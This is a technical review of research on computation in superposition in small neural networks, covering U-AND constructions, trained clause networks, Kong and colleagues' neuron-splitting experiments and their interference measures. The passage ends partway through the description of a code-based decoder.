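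Both constructions spread each AND over several neurons, but they assign the neurons differently. Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set of neurons, and the neurons shared by two inputs' sets compute their AND, whereas Adler and Shavit give each AND its own set. The trained clause networks, in which the variables of a clause share a code, look more like Adler and Shavit's construction.

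| Task | Inputs | Width, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of m features (Hänni and colleagues) | plain | log⁸m/ε² |
| All pairs of m features (Hänni and colleagues) | in superposition | √m/ε², with further logarithms |
| Deep circuit of width m (Hänni and colleagues) | in superposition | m^(2/3)s², with further logarithms |
| Any ordered list of k ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | in superposition, up to two True | between √(k log k) and √k log k |

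The first two rows are consistent with the lower bound in the last, even though k is about m²/2 when all pairs are included. U-AND is a single fixed function, so the parameters don't have to encode a choice between lists of ANDs. The count of hidden neurons also excludes the readout weights, which could be used to select a particular list.

### What the asymptotic formulas leave out

These widths describe how the requirement grows as m or k becomes very large. They omit constant factors, and the logarithms are significant at realistic sizes.

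Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features if the logarithm has base 2. An asymptotic formula doesn't specify the base, and natural logarithms give about 1.3 × 10⁹, which is smaller by a factor of 19. An error of 0.1 multiplies both figures by 100. The base-2 figure then exceeds the 5 × 10¹¹ neurons needed to give each pair its own neuron, while the natural-log figure is about three quarters lower. For 32 inputs, as in the DNF sweep, log⁸m in base 2 is 390,625, but there are only 496 pairs.

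For Adler and Shavit's example with 10,000 ANDs, √k log k is about 920 with natural logarithms, so the true requirement is between 154 neurons and 920 times an unknown constant. Their construction also assumes at most two True inputs. Allowing s True inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a further factor of about s2ˢ log m, and s2ˢ is already 384 when s is six.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give explicit constants for a related problem. They store m features as random directions in a vector and give every pair its own threshold unit, which reads the AND directly from that vector. With s True features, the leading term for the number of dimensions needed ranges from 2s ln m to 16s ln m. The smaller value applies if the threshold is tuned and every output must be right with high probability. The larger applies if the threshold is fixed halfway and the expected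 number of wrong outputs must approach zero. Requiring the expected number to approach zero is stricter because one unusually large reading makes the outputs wrong for many of the pairs that contain that feature, so a few bad cases can dominate the average.

For a million features with ten True, these leading terms come to about 276 and 2,210 dimensions. Li and colleagues' fuller formulas, which keep terms in ln s, give about 1,370 and 2,580. Dropping terms that vanish in the limit thus makes the lower figure five times too small here. (The vector isn't the whole network either, because the pairs still need 5 × 10¹¹ threshold units.)

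### What training finds on U-AND

A trained network's performance on U-AND is impressive only if it beats an untrained network's, and the untrained baseline is surprisingly strong. Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random normal weights and no biases makes every pairwise AND readable at a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The readout for each pair of inputs adds the activations of neurons whose weights on the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

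Suppose the weights are random with a standard deviation of 1, and compare neurons whose weights on x₁ and x₂ have the same sign with neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When only x₁ is True, both groups output 0.40 on average, so the difference is zero. When x₁ and x₂ are both True, the same-sign group averages 0.80 and the opposite-sign group 0.33. Dividing the difference between the groups by 0.47 therefore gives the AND. Being able to read out an AND isn't evidence that training produced it or that later layers use it.

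Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on U-AND to see which solution gradient descent finds. The main setting had 100 inputs, exactly three of them True, and 1,000 hidden neurons. Other runs used 20 to 10,000 neurons. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, and each output had its own trainable readout weights, so only the neurons were limited. Because most pairs have two False inputs, Newgas reweighted the loss to give equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two True inputs.

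The networks learned neither the sparse construction nor one neuron per pair. Every neuron had substantial weights from all the inputs and contributed to every output. Within a neuron, the weights took only two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no recognisable pattern. With these values and a bias of 0.05, any two inputs x₁ and x₂ divide the neurons into four groups:

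| x₁ x₂ | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The other True inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is proportional to s²/n, so accuracy declines gradually as the network gets narrower.

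The dense solution closely resembles a theoretical construction, the random layer. Both readouts compare neurons whose weights agree in sign with neurons whose weights disagree, much as positive and negative witnesses have separate roles in a clause network. When Newgas froze the hidden layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights instead improved the loss by only a constant factor.

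Newgas offers two reasons why training tends to produce dense weights. One is weight decay, which penalizes the squares of the weights, so ten weights of 0.1 incur a smaller penalty than a single weight of 1. Weight decay may explain why the solution stayed dense even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. The other reason is lower noise. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit is less noisy than the sparse construction as long as s grows more slowly than √n/log²m.

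This comparison is less convincing at the sizes of the experiment. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the construction's connection probability, p = log²m/√n, is 0.67 with natural logarithms, which is hardly sparse, and impossibly above 1 with base 2. One can instead choose p freely and put the example weights into Newgas's variance formulas. With three True inputs, the dense circuit is then less noisy than the sparse one only if p is below about 0.03, where two inputs share fewer than one neuron on average. But the formulas leave out an advantage of the dense circuit. Unrelated True inputs always raise the readout in the sparse construction, whereas the dense circuit's positive and negative weights roughly cancel.

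Sparsity also mattered in training. With ten or more True inputs out of 100, the networks began to learn poorer solutions, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Some output about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), a linear function. Another linear function, 0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.25, is within 0.25 of the AND in every case, so only errors below 0.25 show that the ReLUs have contributed anything.

### Newer evidence on computation in superposition

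Another series of experiments uses a simpler target, the ReLU of each input feature separately. In a toy model that Braun and colleagues published in 2025, 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 such functions. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The model embedded its inputs in random directions and copied them to the output through a bypass. Because the directions were not exactly at right angles, the copy contained small errors, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting them. In effect, the target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes the features. The advantage disappeared when they set M to zero. A model trained with the mixing term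 also returned to the ordinary loss as soon as they continued training it without that term.

A change of loss function produced a more convincing case. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. With squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 that of a solution that computes only half of them.

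A simplified comparison shows why the loss exponent matters. Suppose a network can either have an error of 1 on half its features and none on the rest, or the same error e on all of them. The even solution has the lower squared loss if e is below 0.71, but it has the lower fourth-power loss if e is below 0.84, because the fourth power gives large errors more weight relative to small ones.

The learned solution resembles the sparse constructions. Each feature activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. To test whether the codes identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity of one feature onto the code neurons of another. The strongest output then switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. The best codes they built by hand, with five neurons per feature and little overlap, had a loss 12 per cent above the trained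 network's, while random codes with no attempt to reduce overlap had 1.7 to 2 times the trained network's loss.

These experiments are good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. Their task resembles U-AND only loosely, since each output depends on one continuous input and the network doesn't have to combine inputs. It is also unclear whether the fourth-power loss would make a U-AND network sparse, because Newgas's networks differed in task, loss and regularisation all at once.

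A network with one hidden layer does not need the correction layers of the deep construction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites work by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that reports signs of error correction in large language models.

### Two hand-built networks for name pairs

A trained network can also mix a planned mechanism with one that its designers didn't expect, as happened in an experiment on memorising names. The network receives one first name and one last name and has to recognise eight valid combinations. In Boolean terms, the task is to compute a read-once DNF formula with eight two-variable clauses, on inputs with exactly one True variable in each half.

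The researchers first designed a network with six neurons that works like a set of clause codes. One can describe it by numbering the pairs from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. Each digit has two neurons, one for the four pairs with a 0 in that place and one for the four with a 1. Each neuron has a weight of 1 from both names in each of its pairs, and a bias of −1. A valid combination activates three neurons. The names in an invalid combination differ in at least one digit, so they activate at most two, and an output threshold of 2.5 separates valid from invalid combinations. This design needs 2 log₂k neurons for k pairs, or 12 for 64 pairs.

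When the researchers trained a six-neuron network on the task, only some of its neurons worked this way. Others formed opposing pairs that detected invalid combinations, and this method turned out to be enough by itself. Each first name gets its own number, such as 1, 2 or 3, and the matching last name gets the negative of that number. The sum z of the two numbers is zero exactly when the combination is valid. Two neurons, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), detect any nonzero sum. In principle, they can handle any number of name pairs, provided no name appears in more than one.

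Computing any number of ANDs with two neurons is consistent with Adler and Shavit's lower bound on neurons, because that bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight, and here the weights have to become more precise as pairs are added. With 1,000 pairs, each name needs one of 1,000 different numbers, or about 10 bits. The bound on total parameter bits still holds. Specifying one of the 1,000! ways to match the names takes about 8,500 bits, and the 2,000 numbers contain about 20,000.

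The trick also depends on having a single output, which doesn't show which pair is present, and a strict limit on True inputs. Without that limit, first names numbered 1 and 4 could appear with last names numbered −2 and −3, and the network would wrongly report a valid pair because the sum is zero.

### Why the DNF networks failed so early

The provable constructions can compute far more ANDs than they have neurons, whereas the trained DNF networks in the sweep began making errors at around one clause per neuron. These results are compatible because the two settings differ in several ways that affect how many neurons are needed.

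The most important difference is probably the single output. With a separate readout for every AND, a small error in each readout does no harm. But a DNF network with one hidden layer adds up the evidence for all its clauses before it applies a threshold, so the errors add up too. Suppose it has 32 clauses, each with an error of 0.1. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 3.2, more than three times the signal of 1 from a satisfied clause. If they are independent and have mean zero, their sum is typically about √32 × 0.1 = 0.57, which is still above a threshold of ½.

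This also suggests why the limit grew in proportion to the width n. In the constructions, each readout's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The sum of k independent errors then grows as √(k/n), so keeping it constant requires n to grow in proportion to k. This estimate assumes that the network treats clauses independently, and trained networks may do better if they learn weights that make the errors cancel. Adler and Shavit's construction avoids the problem by cleaning up the error in each AND before summing them, but this takes extra layers.

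The inputs were also harder, with longer clauses, many near-misses and more True variables at once. The constructions have analogues for longer clauses, but their guarantees hold for a fixed number of True inputs as m becomes very large. Thirty-two inputs are much too few for these guarantees to be informative.

Limited storage capacity is an unlikely cause. There are 35,960 possible clauses of four variables among 32, and specifying 32 of them in any order takes about 367 bits. A network with 32 neurons has 1,024 input weights, so it would need to store about 0.36 bits per weight. The same calculation gives 0.39 bits for 16 neurons and 16 clauses, and 0.33 bits for 64 neurons and 64 clauses. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes a small network that learned a random table of bits and stored about 2 bits per parameter, more than the 1.58 bits of the paper's best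 hand-designed solution. Memorising a table is a different task, but the result shows that gradient descent can store several times as much information in each weight.

Finally, the constructions show only that good weights exist. Shi and colleagues stress that the proofs do not guarantee that gradient descent will find them. To separate this explanation from the others, one could design the best possible network by hand for 32 neurons and 64 four-variable clauses, test it on the sweep's data, and then continue training from its weights. If its error were well below that of the trained networks and stayed there, the limit in the sweep would come from the search for weights rather than the architecture. Failing to design such a network would be less informative, because a better one might still exist.

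## Splitting neurons to test whether interference causes errors

Making a clause network wider usually lowers its error, but this doesn't show that its clauses were interfering with one another, because the weights that come with the new neurons might help in some other way. Kong and colleagues separate the effect of adding neurons from that of adding weights with *Fixed Parameter Expansion* (FPE), which increases the number of neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same. They present it as an experimental probe rather than a method ready for practical use.

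### Dividing a neuron's inputs among copies

The procedure starts from a *dense* network, in which every variable has a weight to every hidden neuron:

1. Train the dense network for 25 epochs.
2. Replace each neuron with α copies that have the same input weights, bias and output weight. In the Boolean experiments, α is 2 or 4.
3. Divide the input variables among the copies of each neuron. Every variable keeps its weight on one copy and gets a permanent zero on the others.
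4. Set the smallest remaining weights to zero until the network has as many non-zero weights as before.
5. Train for another 25 epochs, leaving the zeros in place.

The dense network also trains for another 25 epochs with the same settings, so the compared networks receive equal training. By the time of the split, the networks had reached at least 95 per cent of their fully converged performance.

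Step 4 is necessary because every copy has its own output weight. A network with 32 variables, eight neurons and one output has 256 input weights and eight output weights, or 264 in total. Splitting with α = 2 keeps the 256 input weights but doubles the output weights to 16, so eight of the 272 weights must be removed to return to 264. The published estimate of how many weights to remove leaves out the copied biases, so the split network has eight more biases than the dense one, probably too few to matter.

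Kong and colleagues divide the variables in two ways. A *clause split* keeps the four variables of each clause on the same copy, which requires knowing the formula. A *random split* divides the variables without regard to the clauses.

A small example shows why this choice matters. Let one neuron serve both clauses of (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₆ ∧ x₇ ∧ x₈), with weights of 1 and a bias of −3. The clause split gives x₁ to x₄ to one copy and x₅ to x₈ to the other. The random split happens to put x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆ together. Before any further training, the neuron and its copies give these total outputs:

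| True variables | Formula | Original neuron | Clause split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | True | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₅ | False | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₅, x₆ | False | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original neuron doesn't distinguish between the three inputs. The clause split corrects both errors and still detects the satisfied clause. The random split corrects one error but no longer detects the clause, because neither copy receives more than two of the clause's variables. Further training can adjust the weights and biases but can't restore the missing connections.

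### Eight clauses on eight neurons

In their illustrative case, Kong and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons on a formula with eight clauses, then split it with α = 2. They trained for 1,000 epochs before and 1,000 after the split, instead of 25 each, so that the codes would develop fully. The results were:

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy | Share of the dense network's errors removed |
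|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% | – |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% | 47% |
| Clause split | 16 | 99.4% | 97% |

The dense network trained for the same 2,000 epochs and still got more than one input in five wrong, so too little training is unlikely to explain its errors. The clause-split network had clear codes for all eight clauses, compared with four in the dense network. The random-split network's codes were more fragmented.

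In this case, eight neurons' worth of weights is enough to evaluate the formula almost perfectly when the weights are arranged correctly across 16 neurons. The result doesn't yet show why the arrangement works, because the clause split simultaneously adds neurons, separates clauses, and builds the correct grouping of variables into the network. The random split is the more informative comparison because it adds the same number of neurons without using any information about the formula.

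### Varying the neurons and the clauses

The larger experiments again use 25 epochs per stage and average over five trials. Kong and colleagues report relative improvement, the gain in accuracy divided by the dense network's accuracy. In the illustrative case, this is 26 per cent for the clause split and 13 per cent for the random split.

With eight clauses, the improvement was largest in the narrowest networks and smaller in wider ones. The clause split consistently did better than the random split, which often did better than the dense network. One would expect this pattern if splitting relieves a shortage of neurons, but part of the decline with width is a ceiling effect. A dense network with 80 per cent accuracy can improve by at most 25 per cent in relative terms, while one with 95 per cent accuracy can improve by only about 5 per cent. The share of errors removed would be a better measure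 for comparing networks of different widths.

With eight neurons, the improvement grew as Kong and colleagues added clauses, then levelled off at around 16. They suggest that the network's ability to separate clauses eventually reaches a limit, even with more neurons. This is plausible because at 32 clauses and α = 4, each copy still receives eight whole clauses, as many as a dense neuron in the illustrative case.

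Adding clauses also makes the data harder because the generator sets more variables to True for longer formulas. A True input has 4 to 8 True variables outside its chosen clause when there are eight clauses, and 28 to 44 when there are 32. Every neuron then receives more irrelevant input, so the plateau can't be due to the number of features alone. Keeping the number of True variables constant while adding clauses would separate the two effects.

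The improvement persisted when Kong and colleagues increased the numbers of neurons and clauses together. This is good evidence that the ratio of clauses to neurons matters, and that splitting helps larger networks too.

### Five measures of interference

Accuracy doesn't show what changed inside the network, so Kong and colleagues also measure how much the clauses overlap. Three of their measures use only the weights.

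The *Gram matrix* compares the columns of the input-weight matrix W₁, which has one row per neuron and one column per variable:

G = W₁ᵀW₁

Each entry of G is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of two variables' weights. With 32 variables, G is a 32 × 32 matrix. If the network has a separate code for each clause, large entries form 4 × 4 blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside the blocks are small. In the illustrative case, the clause-split network had strong blocks and the random-split network had weaker ones.

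*Neuron cosine similarity* compares rows instead of columns. For two neurons with input weights u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the neurons weight the variables in the same proportions, and 0 means their weight vectors are at right angles. Kong and colleagues average this value over all pairs of neurons. With eight original neurons and eight clauses, the average was 0.291 for the dense networks, 0.150 after a clause split and 0.171 after a random split.

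*Feature capacity* measures how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. If wᵢ is the weight vector of feature i, then

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features with the same direction have a capacity of ½ each. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, developed the measure to study which features a network represents when it has too few dimensions for all of them. They prove that the capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of neurons.

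Kong and colleagues treat each clause as a feature and add up the features' capacities. For eight clauses, the total rose from 3.94 in the dense networks to 6.98 after a clause split and 6.85 after a random split. They read high capacity as a sign that neurons are less polysemantic. Capacity alone can't establish this because, as Scherlis and colleagues point out, rotating all the weight vectors together can make single-feature neurons polysemantic without changing any capacity.

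The *edge collision rate* is based on the network's activity. For each test input, Kong and colleagues identify the satisfied clause and trace the connections that contribute to the neurons' activations. The rate is the share of connections that at least two clauses use. Because the clauses share no variables, these collisions presumably arise when extra True variables help activate a neuron. Clause-split networks generally had a lower rate than dense ones, though in some settings the difference wasn't large.

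The last measure tests whether the Gram matrix reveals the clauses. Kong and colleagues sort the variables into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and compare the groups with the true clauses. The simplest score is the share of variable pairs on which the two groupings agree, but it is misleadingly high. Of the 496 pairs among 32 variables, only 48 belong to the same clause, so a clustering that puts every variable in its own group agrees on 90 per cent. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for chance:

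ARI = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The expected agreement for random groups of four is 82.5 per cent, so an agreement of 95 per cent corresponds to an ARI of about 0.71. Perfect recovery corresponds to an ARI of 1. Clause-split networks had a higher ARI than dense ones in every setting. Dense networks also improved as they got wider.

### What the zeros do without any training

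These measures all appear to confirm that splitting reduces interference, but they are not all separate evidence, because step 3 of the procedure changes several of them before the split network has trained.

Cosine similarity is the clearest case. Two copies of the same neuron have no input variables in common, so their cosine similarity is zero. Copies of two different neurons share only some of their variables. Any one pair of these copies keeps about 1/α² of the products that made up the original u · v, while each weight vector's length falls to about 1/√α of the original. Their average cosine similarity therefore falls to about 1/α of its former value. This estimate comes from arithmetic, not from the paper. Starting from the dense average of 0.291 and including the pairs at zero, it predicts averages of about 0.14 for α = 2 and 0.07 for α = 4. The measured averages after further training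 were 0.150, slightly higher than predicted, and 0.171, considerably higher. The zeros introduced by splitting can account for the whole decrease, and further training seems to have made the neurons a little more alike again.

Feature capacity is harder to interpret because two limits apply to its total. No clause can have a capacity above 1, so the total can't exceed the number of clauses. Scherlis and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the number of neurons either. With eight original neurons and eight or fewer clauses, the number of clauses sets the limit before and after the split. With more than eight clauses, the number of neurons limits the dense network, and splitting raises that limit. At 32 clauses, the dense networks already had a total capacity of 7.70 out of a possible 8, so any large gain had to come from adding neurons.

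A rough estimate shows how much capacity the zeros add. Suppose all clause vectors have the same length and capacity, and the split distributes the clauses evenly among the copies. With eight clauses and α = 4, each copy receives two clauses. Only 4 of the 28 pairs of clauses then still share a copy, so the squared overlaps should shrink to about one seventh. The dense capacity of 3.94 corresponds to 0.493 per clause, or a total squared cosine of 1.03 with the other clauses. Dividing this by 7 gives 0.147, for a capacity of 1/1.147 = 0.87 per clause and 6.98 in total. The following table repeats the estimate for each formula size, using no information from the split networks:

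| Clauses | Dense | Random split | Clause split | Clause split, estimated from the zeros alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.78 | 2.74 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.91 | 5.27 | 5.48 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 3.94 | 6.85 | 6.98 | 6.98 |
| 10 | 4.82 | 7.83 | 7.85 | 8.40 |
| 15 | 5.58 | 10.90 | 10.79 | 11.22 |
| 20 | 5.81 | 12.00 | 13.07 | 13.21 |
| 25 | 6.22 | 15.00 | 14.21 | 15.02 |
| 32 | 7.70 | 13.80 | 16.87 | 18.68 |

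The estimate assumes α = 4, because α = 2 would give only 16 neurons, which makes a total of 16.87 impossible. The estimate is within 11 per cent of the measured value in every row. The exact match at eight clauses is surely luck, since the assumptions are crude. But the estimate leaves little for further training to explain, so the rise in capacity isn't evidence that the split network learned to separate its clauses better.

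The Gram matrix of a clause-split network has the same problem. The zeros remove many of the products between variables from different clauses but none of those within a clause, which makes the blocks stand out. The ARI for a clause split is also partly circular, because the researchers used the true clauses to place the zeros and then checked whether clustering could recover the clauses. A random split would avoid this circularity, since its zeros contain no information about the clauses, so an ARI above that of the dense network would have to come from training.

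The measures are still useful because they confirm that the intervention reduced the overlap between clauses, which an experiment on interference should check. To learn what training adds, one could compute all five right after step 4 and again at the end.

### Whether the measures predict accuracy

Kong and colleagues also found that, across networks with different numbers of neurons, gains in accuracy were strongly correlated with gains in capacity and drops in cosine similarity. Width is an obvious common cause, because a wide dense network has both less overlap to remove and fewer errors to correct.

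Capacity distinguishes split networks from dense ones, but it doesn't predict which kind of split works better. Clause splits were consistently more accurate than random splits, yet the two had almost the same capacity, and random splits had the higher average capacity at three of the eight formula sizes. Capacity and accuracy also diverged as the number of clauses grew. Between 15 and 32 clauses, the ratio of clause-split to dense capacity rose from 1.93 to 2.19, while the gain in accuracy had already levelled off at around 16.

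### The coverage and collision argument

Kong and colleagues give a theoretical reason why even random splits should help. They compare a dense network of r neurons with a sparse one of αr neurons, where each sparse neuron receives d = m/α of the m variables, chosen at random. The formula has N clauses of k literals.

A neuron *covers* a clause if it receives all of the clause's variables. Without them, it can't compute the AND on its own. The probability that a particular sparse neuron covers a particular clause is

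p = (d/m) × ((d − 1)/(m − 1)) × … × ((d − k + 1)/(m − k + 1)) ≈ 1/αᵏ

If the neurons' selections are independent, all αr of them miss the clause with probability (1 − p)^(αr), or about e^(−r/αᵏ⁻¹). The probability that the network misses at least one of the N clauses is at most N times as large. To keep it below ε, the dense network must have had at least

r > αᵏ⁻¹ ln(N/ε)

neurons. With enough neurons to start from, a random selection will therefore cover every clause.

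A *collision* occurs when one neuron covers two clauses. In the dense network, every neuron covers all N clauses, so r neurons have r × N(N − 1)/2 collisions. In the sparse network, a neuron covers two clauses only if it receives all 2k of their variables, which happens with probability about 1/α²ᵏ. The sparse network has α times as many neurons, so its expected number of collisions is about 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹ of the dense number, or 1/128 for α = 2 and k = 4.

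A neuron must connect to k variables to cover one clause but to 2k for a collision, so collisions disappear much faster than coverage. Kong and colleagues treat collisions as a sign of how difficult training is, because a neuron that covers several clauses receives conflicting updates to its weights. A collision is an opportunity for interference rather than an error in reading a feature, and it counts even if the trained weights from one of the clauses are all zero. A dense network with 80 neurons has ten times as many collisions as one with eight, although the wider network should make fewer errors. The count is useful only for comparing networks derived from the same original.

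The derivation also treats each neuron's variables as chosen independently, whereas FPE assigns every variable to exactly one copy of each original neuron. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

### The argument at eight neurons

The argument is sound when r is large enough. This subsection applies it to the illustrative case, using this report's own calculations rather than figures from the paper.

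With α = 2, k = 4, N = 8 and a 5 per cent chance of missing a clause, the condition is r > 8 × ln(160), or at least 41 neurons. For 32 variables, the exact value of p is 0.051 rather than 1/16, which raises the minimum to 49. The illustrative network had eight neurons, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 2.9 on the chance of missing a clause. That bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

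One can also calculate the coverage for the disjoint splits that FPE really uses. All four variables of a clause land on the same copy of a given neuron with probability

2 × (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ≈ 0.10

When the neurons are split at random, the chance that none of the eight original neurons keeps a clause's four literals together is about 0.43. An average of 3.4 of the eight clauses therefore have no neuron that receives all four of their literals. With α = 4, the average is 7.5.

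A clause split, by contrast, keeps every clause complete on one copy of every original neuron. With four clauses on each copy, 12 of the 28 pairs of clauses also stay together. Ignoring the few weights that step 4 removes, the three networks compare as follows:

| | Dense | Random split | Clause split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons that cover a given clause | 8 | 0.8 on average | 8 |
| Clauses that no neuron covers | 0 | 3.4 on average | 0 |
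| Collisions in the whole network | 224 | 0.5 on average | 96 |
| Test accuracy | 78.7% | 88.7% | 99.4% |

The clause split is more than ten points more accurate than the random split despite having nearly 200 times as many collisions, so fewer collisions alone can't explain the ranking. Coverage alone can't explain it either, because the dense network covers every clause as often as the clause-split network does. Of the three networks, only the clause-split one reduces collisions without losing coverage.

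Under a looser definition of collision, the networks with fewer collisions are more accurate. If a collision is any pair of variables from different clauses that share a neuron, each original neuron has 448 collisions in the dense network, about 217 after a random split and 192 after a clause split. But the two splits have similar counts despite a large gap in accuracy. They differ much more in how many pairs from the same clause they keep together. The clause split keeps 48 and the random split keeps about 23. At this size, much of the clause split's advantage probably comes from preserving the groups of variables that an AND needs.

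### How a clause can survive a random split

The random-split network reached 88.7 per cent accuracy, compared with the roughly 79 per cent it would have reached if it had completely missed 3.4 clauses and made no other mistakes. The split may have been lucky, since about one random split in four should leave no more than two clauses uncovered. The network may also have computed some clauses without covering them.

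The second possibility fits the multi-neuron codes of Adler and colleagues, since no single neuron then has to detect the whole clause. For example, suppose one neuron receives x₁, x₂ and x₃, and another receives x₂, x₃ and x₄:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

The total is 2 when all four variables are True and at most 1 when any of them is False, so an output threshold of 1.5 detects the clause. Suitable neurons are common after a random split with α = 2, because for a given clause, about half of the original neurons have a copy with exactly three of its four variables.

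This solution is more fragile than a neuron that covers the clause. A near-miss input can produce an output of 1, so two near-misses in different clauses can add up to 2, the same as a satisfied clause. A neuron with all four variables and a bias of −3 outputs 0 for both near-misses. The random-split network could therefore recognise more clauses than the coverage count implies and still perform well below the clause-split one. Testing the random-split network separately on True inputs for covered and uncovered clauses could check this.

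### The case for reduced collisions

Kong and colleagues conclude that "reduced collisions, not precise assignment, are a primary driver" of the gains, which leaves room for other causes. The coverage figures support part of this claim. A random split destroys about 90 per cent of the places where a neuron covers a clause, which should do serious harm, yet the network improved by ten points. Splitting must therefore bring a benefit that outweighs the damage and doesn't depend on knowing the clauses.

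The second half of the phrase is harder to accept for the Boolean task. In the illustrative case, the random split achieved slightly less than half of the clause split's gain, and clause splits stayed ahead throughout the sweeps. Precise assignment clearly matters there. (It made little difference in the experiments on images, where nobody knows the true features.)

The quadratic toy model of Scherlis and colleagues gives another reason to expect that less overlap lowers error. Its target is a weighted sum of squared inputs, and the network has to produce that sum with too few neurons, each of which squares its total input. Like a DNF network with one output, it adds everything up into a single number. Scherlis and colleagues derive the expected loss exactly, and interference contributes

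2 Σᵢ nᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

where nᵢ is the squared length of feature i's weight vector. For a feature with nᵢ = 1, raising its capacity from ½ to 1 removes a penalty of 2. More capacity always helps in this model. Each term of the target depends on just one input, however, so there is nothing like an AND for a split to break apart. The clause task adds that cost, which may be why capacity doesn't predict the difference between the two kinds of split.

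### Width without features

The benefit of a random split might also have little to do with clauses or features. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports that image classifiers improved significantly when the researchers widened them and removed weights at random to keep the number of weights constant. They chose which weights to remove before training and kept them at zero throughout. Most of the gain came from the width itself, until the neurons had so few connections that even training accuracy suffered.

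The study's proposed explanation is based on the behaviour of infinitely wide networks rather than on interference. In the limit of infinite width, a randomly initialised network behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from the similarity between inputs, as measured by a function called the kernel. The researchers found a surprisingly strong correlation between a sparse network's performance and how close its kernel was to the infinite-width one. The two explanations may be compatible, since less overlap between neurons could help bring the kernel closer to its limit. But we would expect a gain from random splitting under either explanation, so observing one doesn't show which is right.

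Extra neurons make it easier to give every clause a distinct code, since eight positive witnesses form 28 pairs and four form only six. Each extra ReLU also adds a threshold. A network with 16 neurons might therefore do better than one with eight even if sharing neurons had never caused an error.

An experiment could rule out all of these explanations by keeping the number of neurons the same as well. With eight clauses and α = 2, a clause split doesn't have to put four clauses on each copy. Uneven splits change how many pairs of clauses stay together:

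| Clauses on the two copies | Pairs of clauses that stay together |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12 |
| 5 and 3 | 13 |
| 6 and 2 | 16 |
| 7 and 1 | 21 |

All four versions have 16 neurons, the same number of weights and full coverage of every clause. If accuracy fell steadily from the first row to the last, sharing would be the most likely cause, although the uneven versions also have some neurons with very few inputs.

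A companion experiment could reduce coverage while leaving the sharing almost unchanged. One would start from the even split, pick a clause on each copy of a neuron, and swap one variable between them. This breaks both clauses on that neuron but raises the number of variable pairs from different clauses only from 192 to 198. Repeating the swap on more and more neurons would show how much accuracy a network loses when its clauses are incomplete, and so how much of the gap between 88.7 and 99.4 per cent is due to coverage.

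## Checking whether an explanation accounts for the network

Knowing the formula doesn't show how a network computes it, so an explanation based on codes needs to be tested separately. One way is to use the explanation to compute outputs and measure how often they match the network's.

### Classifying from the codes alone

Adler and colleagues tried this on their consecutive-four task, which asks whether any four consecutive variables out of 128 are True. The target is an OR of 125 four-variable ANDs, and neighbouring clauses share three variables. The network had 128 hidden neurons and reached 99 per cent test accuracy after 20 epochs on 10,000 inputs.

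The code for a given position consists of the positive witnesses with a 4P pattern on the four variables that start there. The codes contained 12.8 neurons on average, all with a negative bias. The researchers then built a decoder that works in three steps:

1. Run an input through the hidden layer and keep only the outputs of the positive witnesses.
2. Compare the output of each code neuron with what it would be if only the code's four variables were True. The output may fall short by up to 1.9 times the largest weight in a window of eight variables.
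3. Report a match at a position if every neuron in its code passes.

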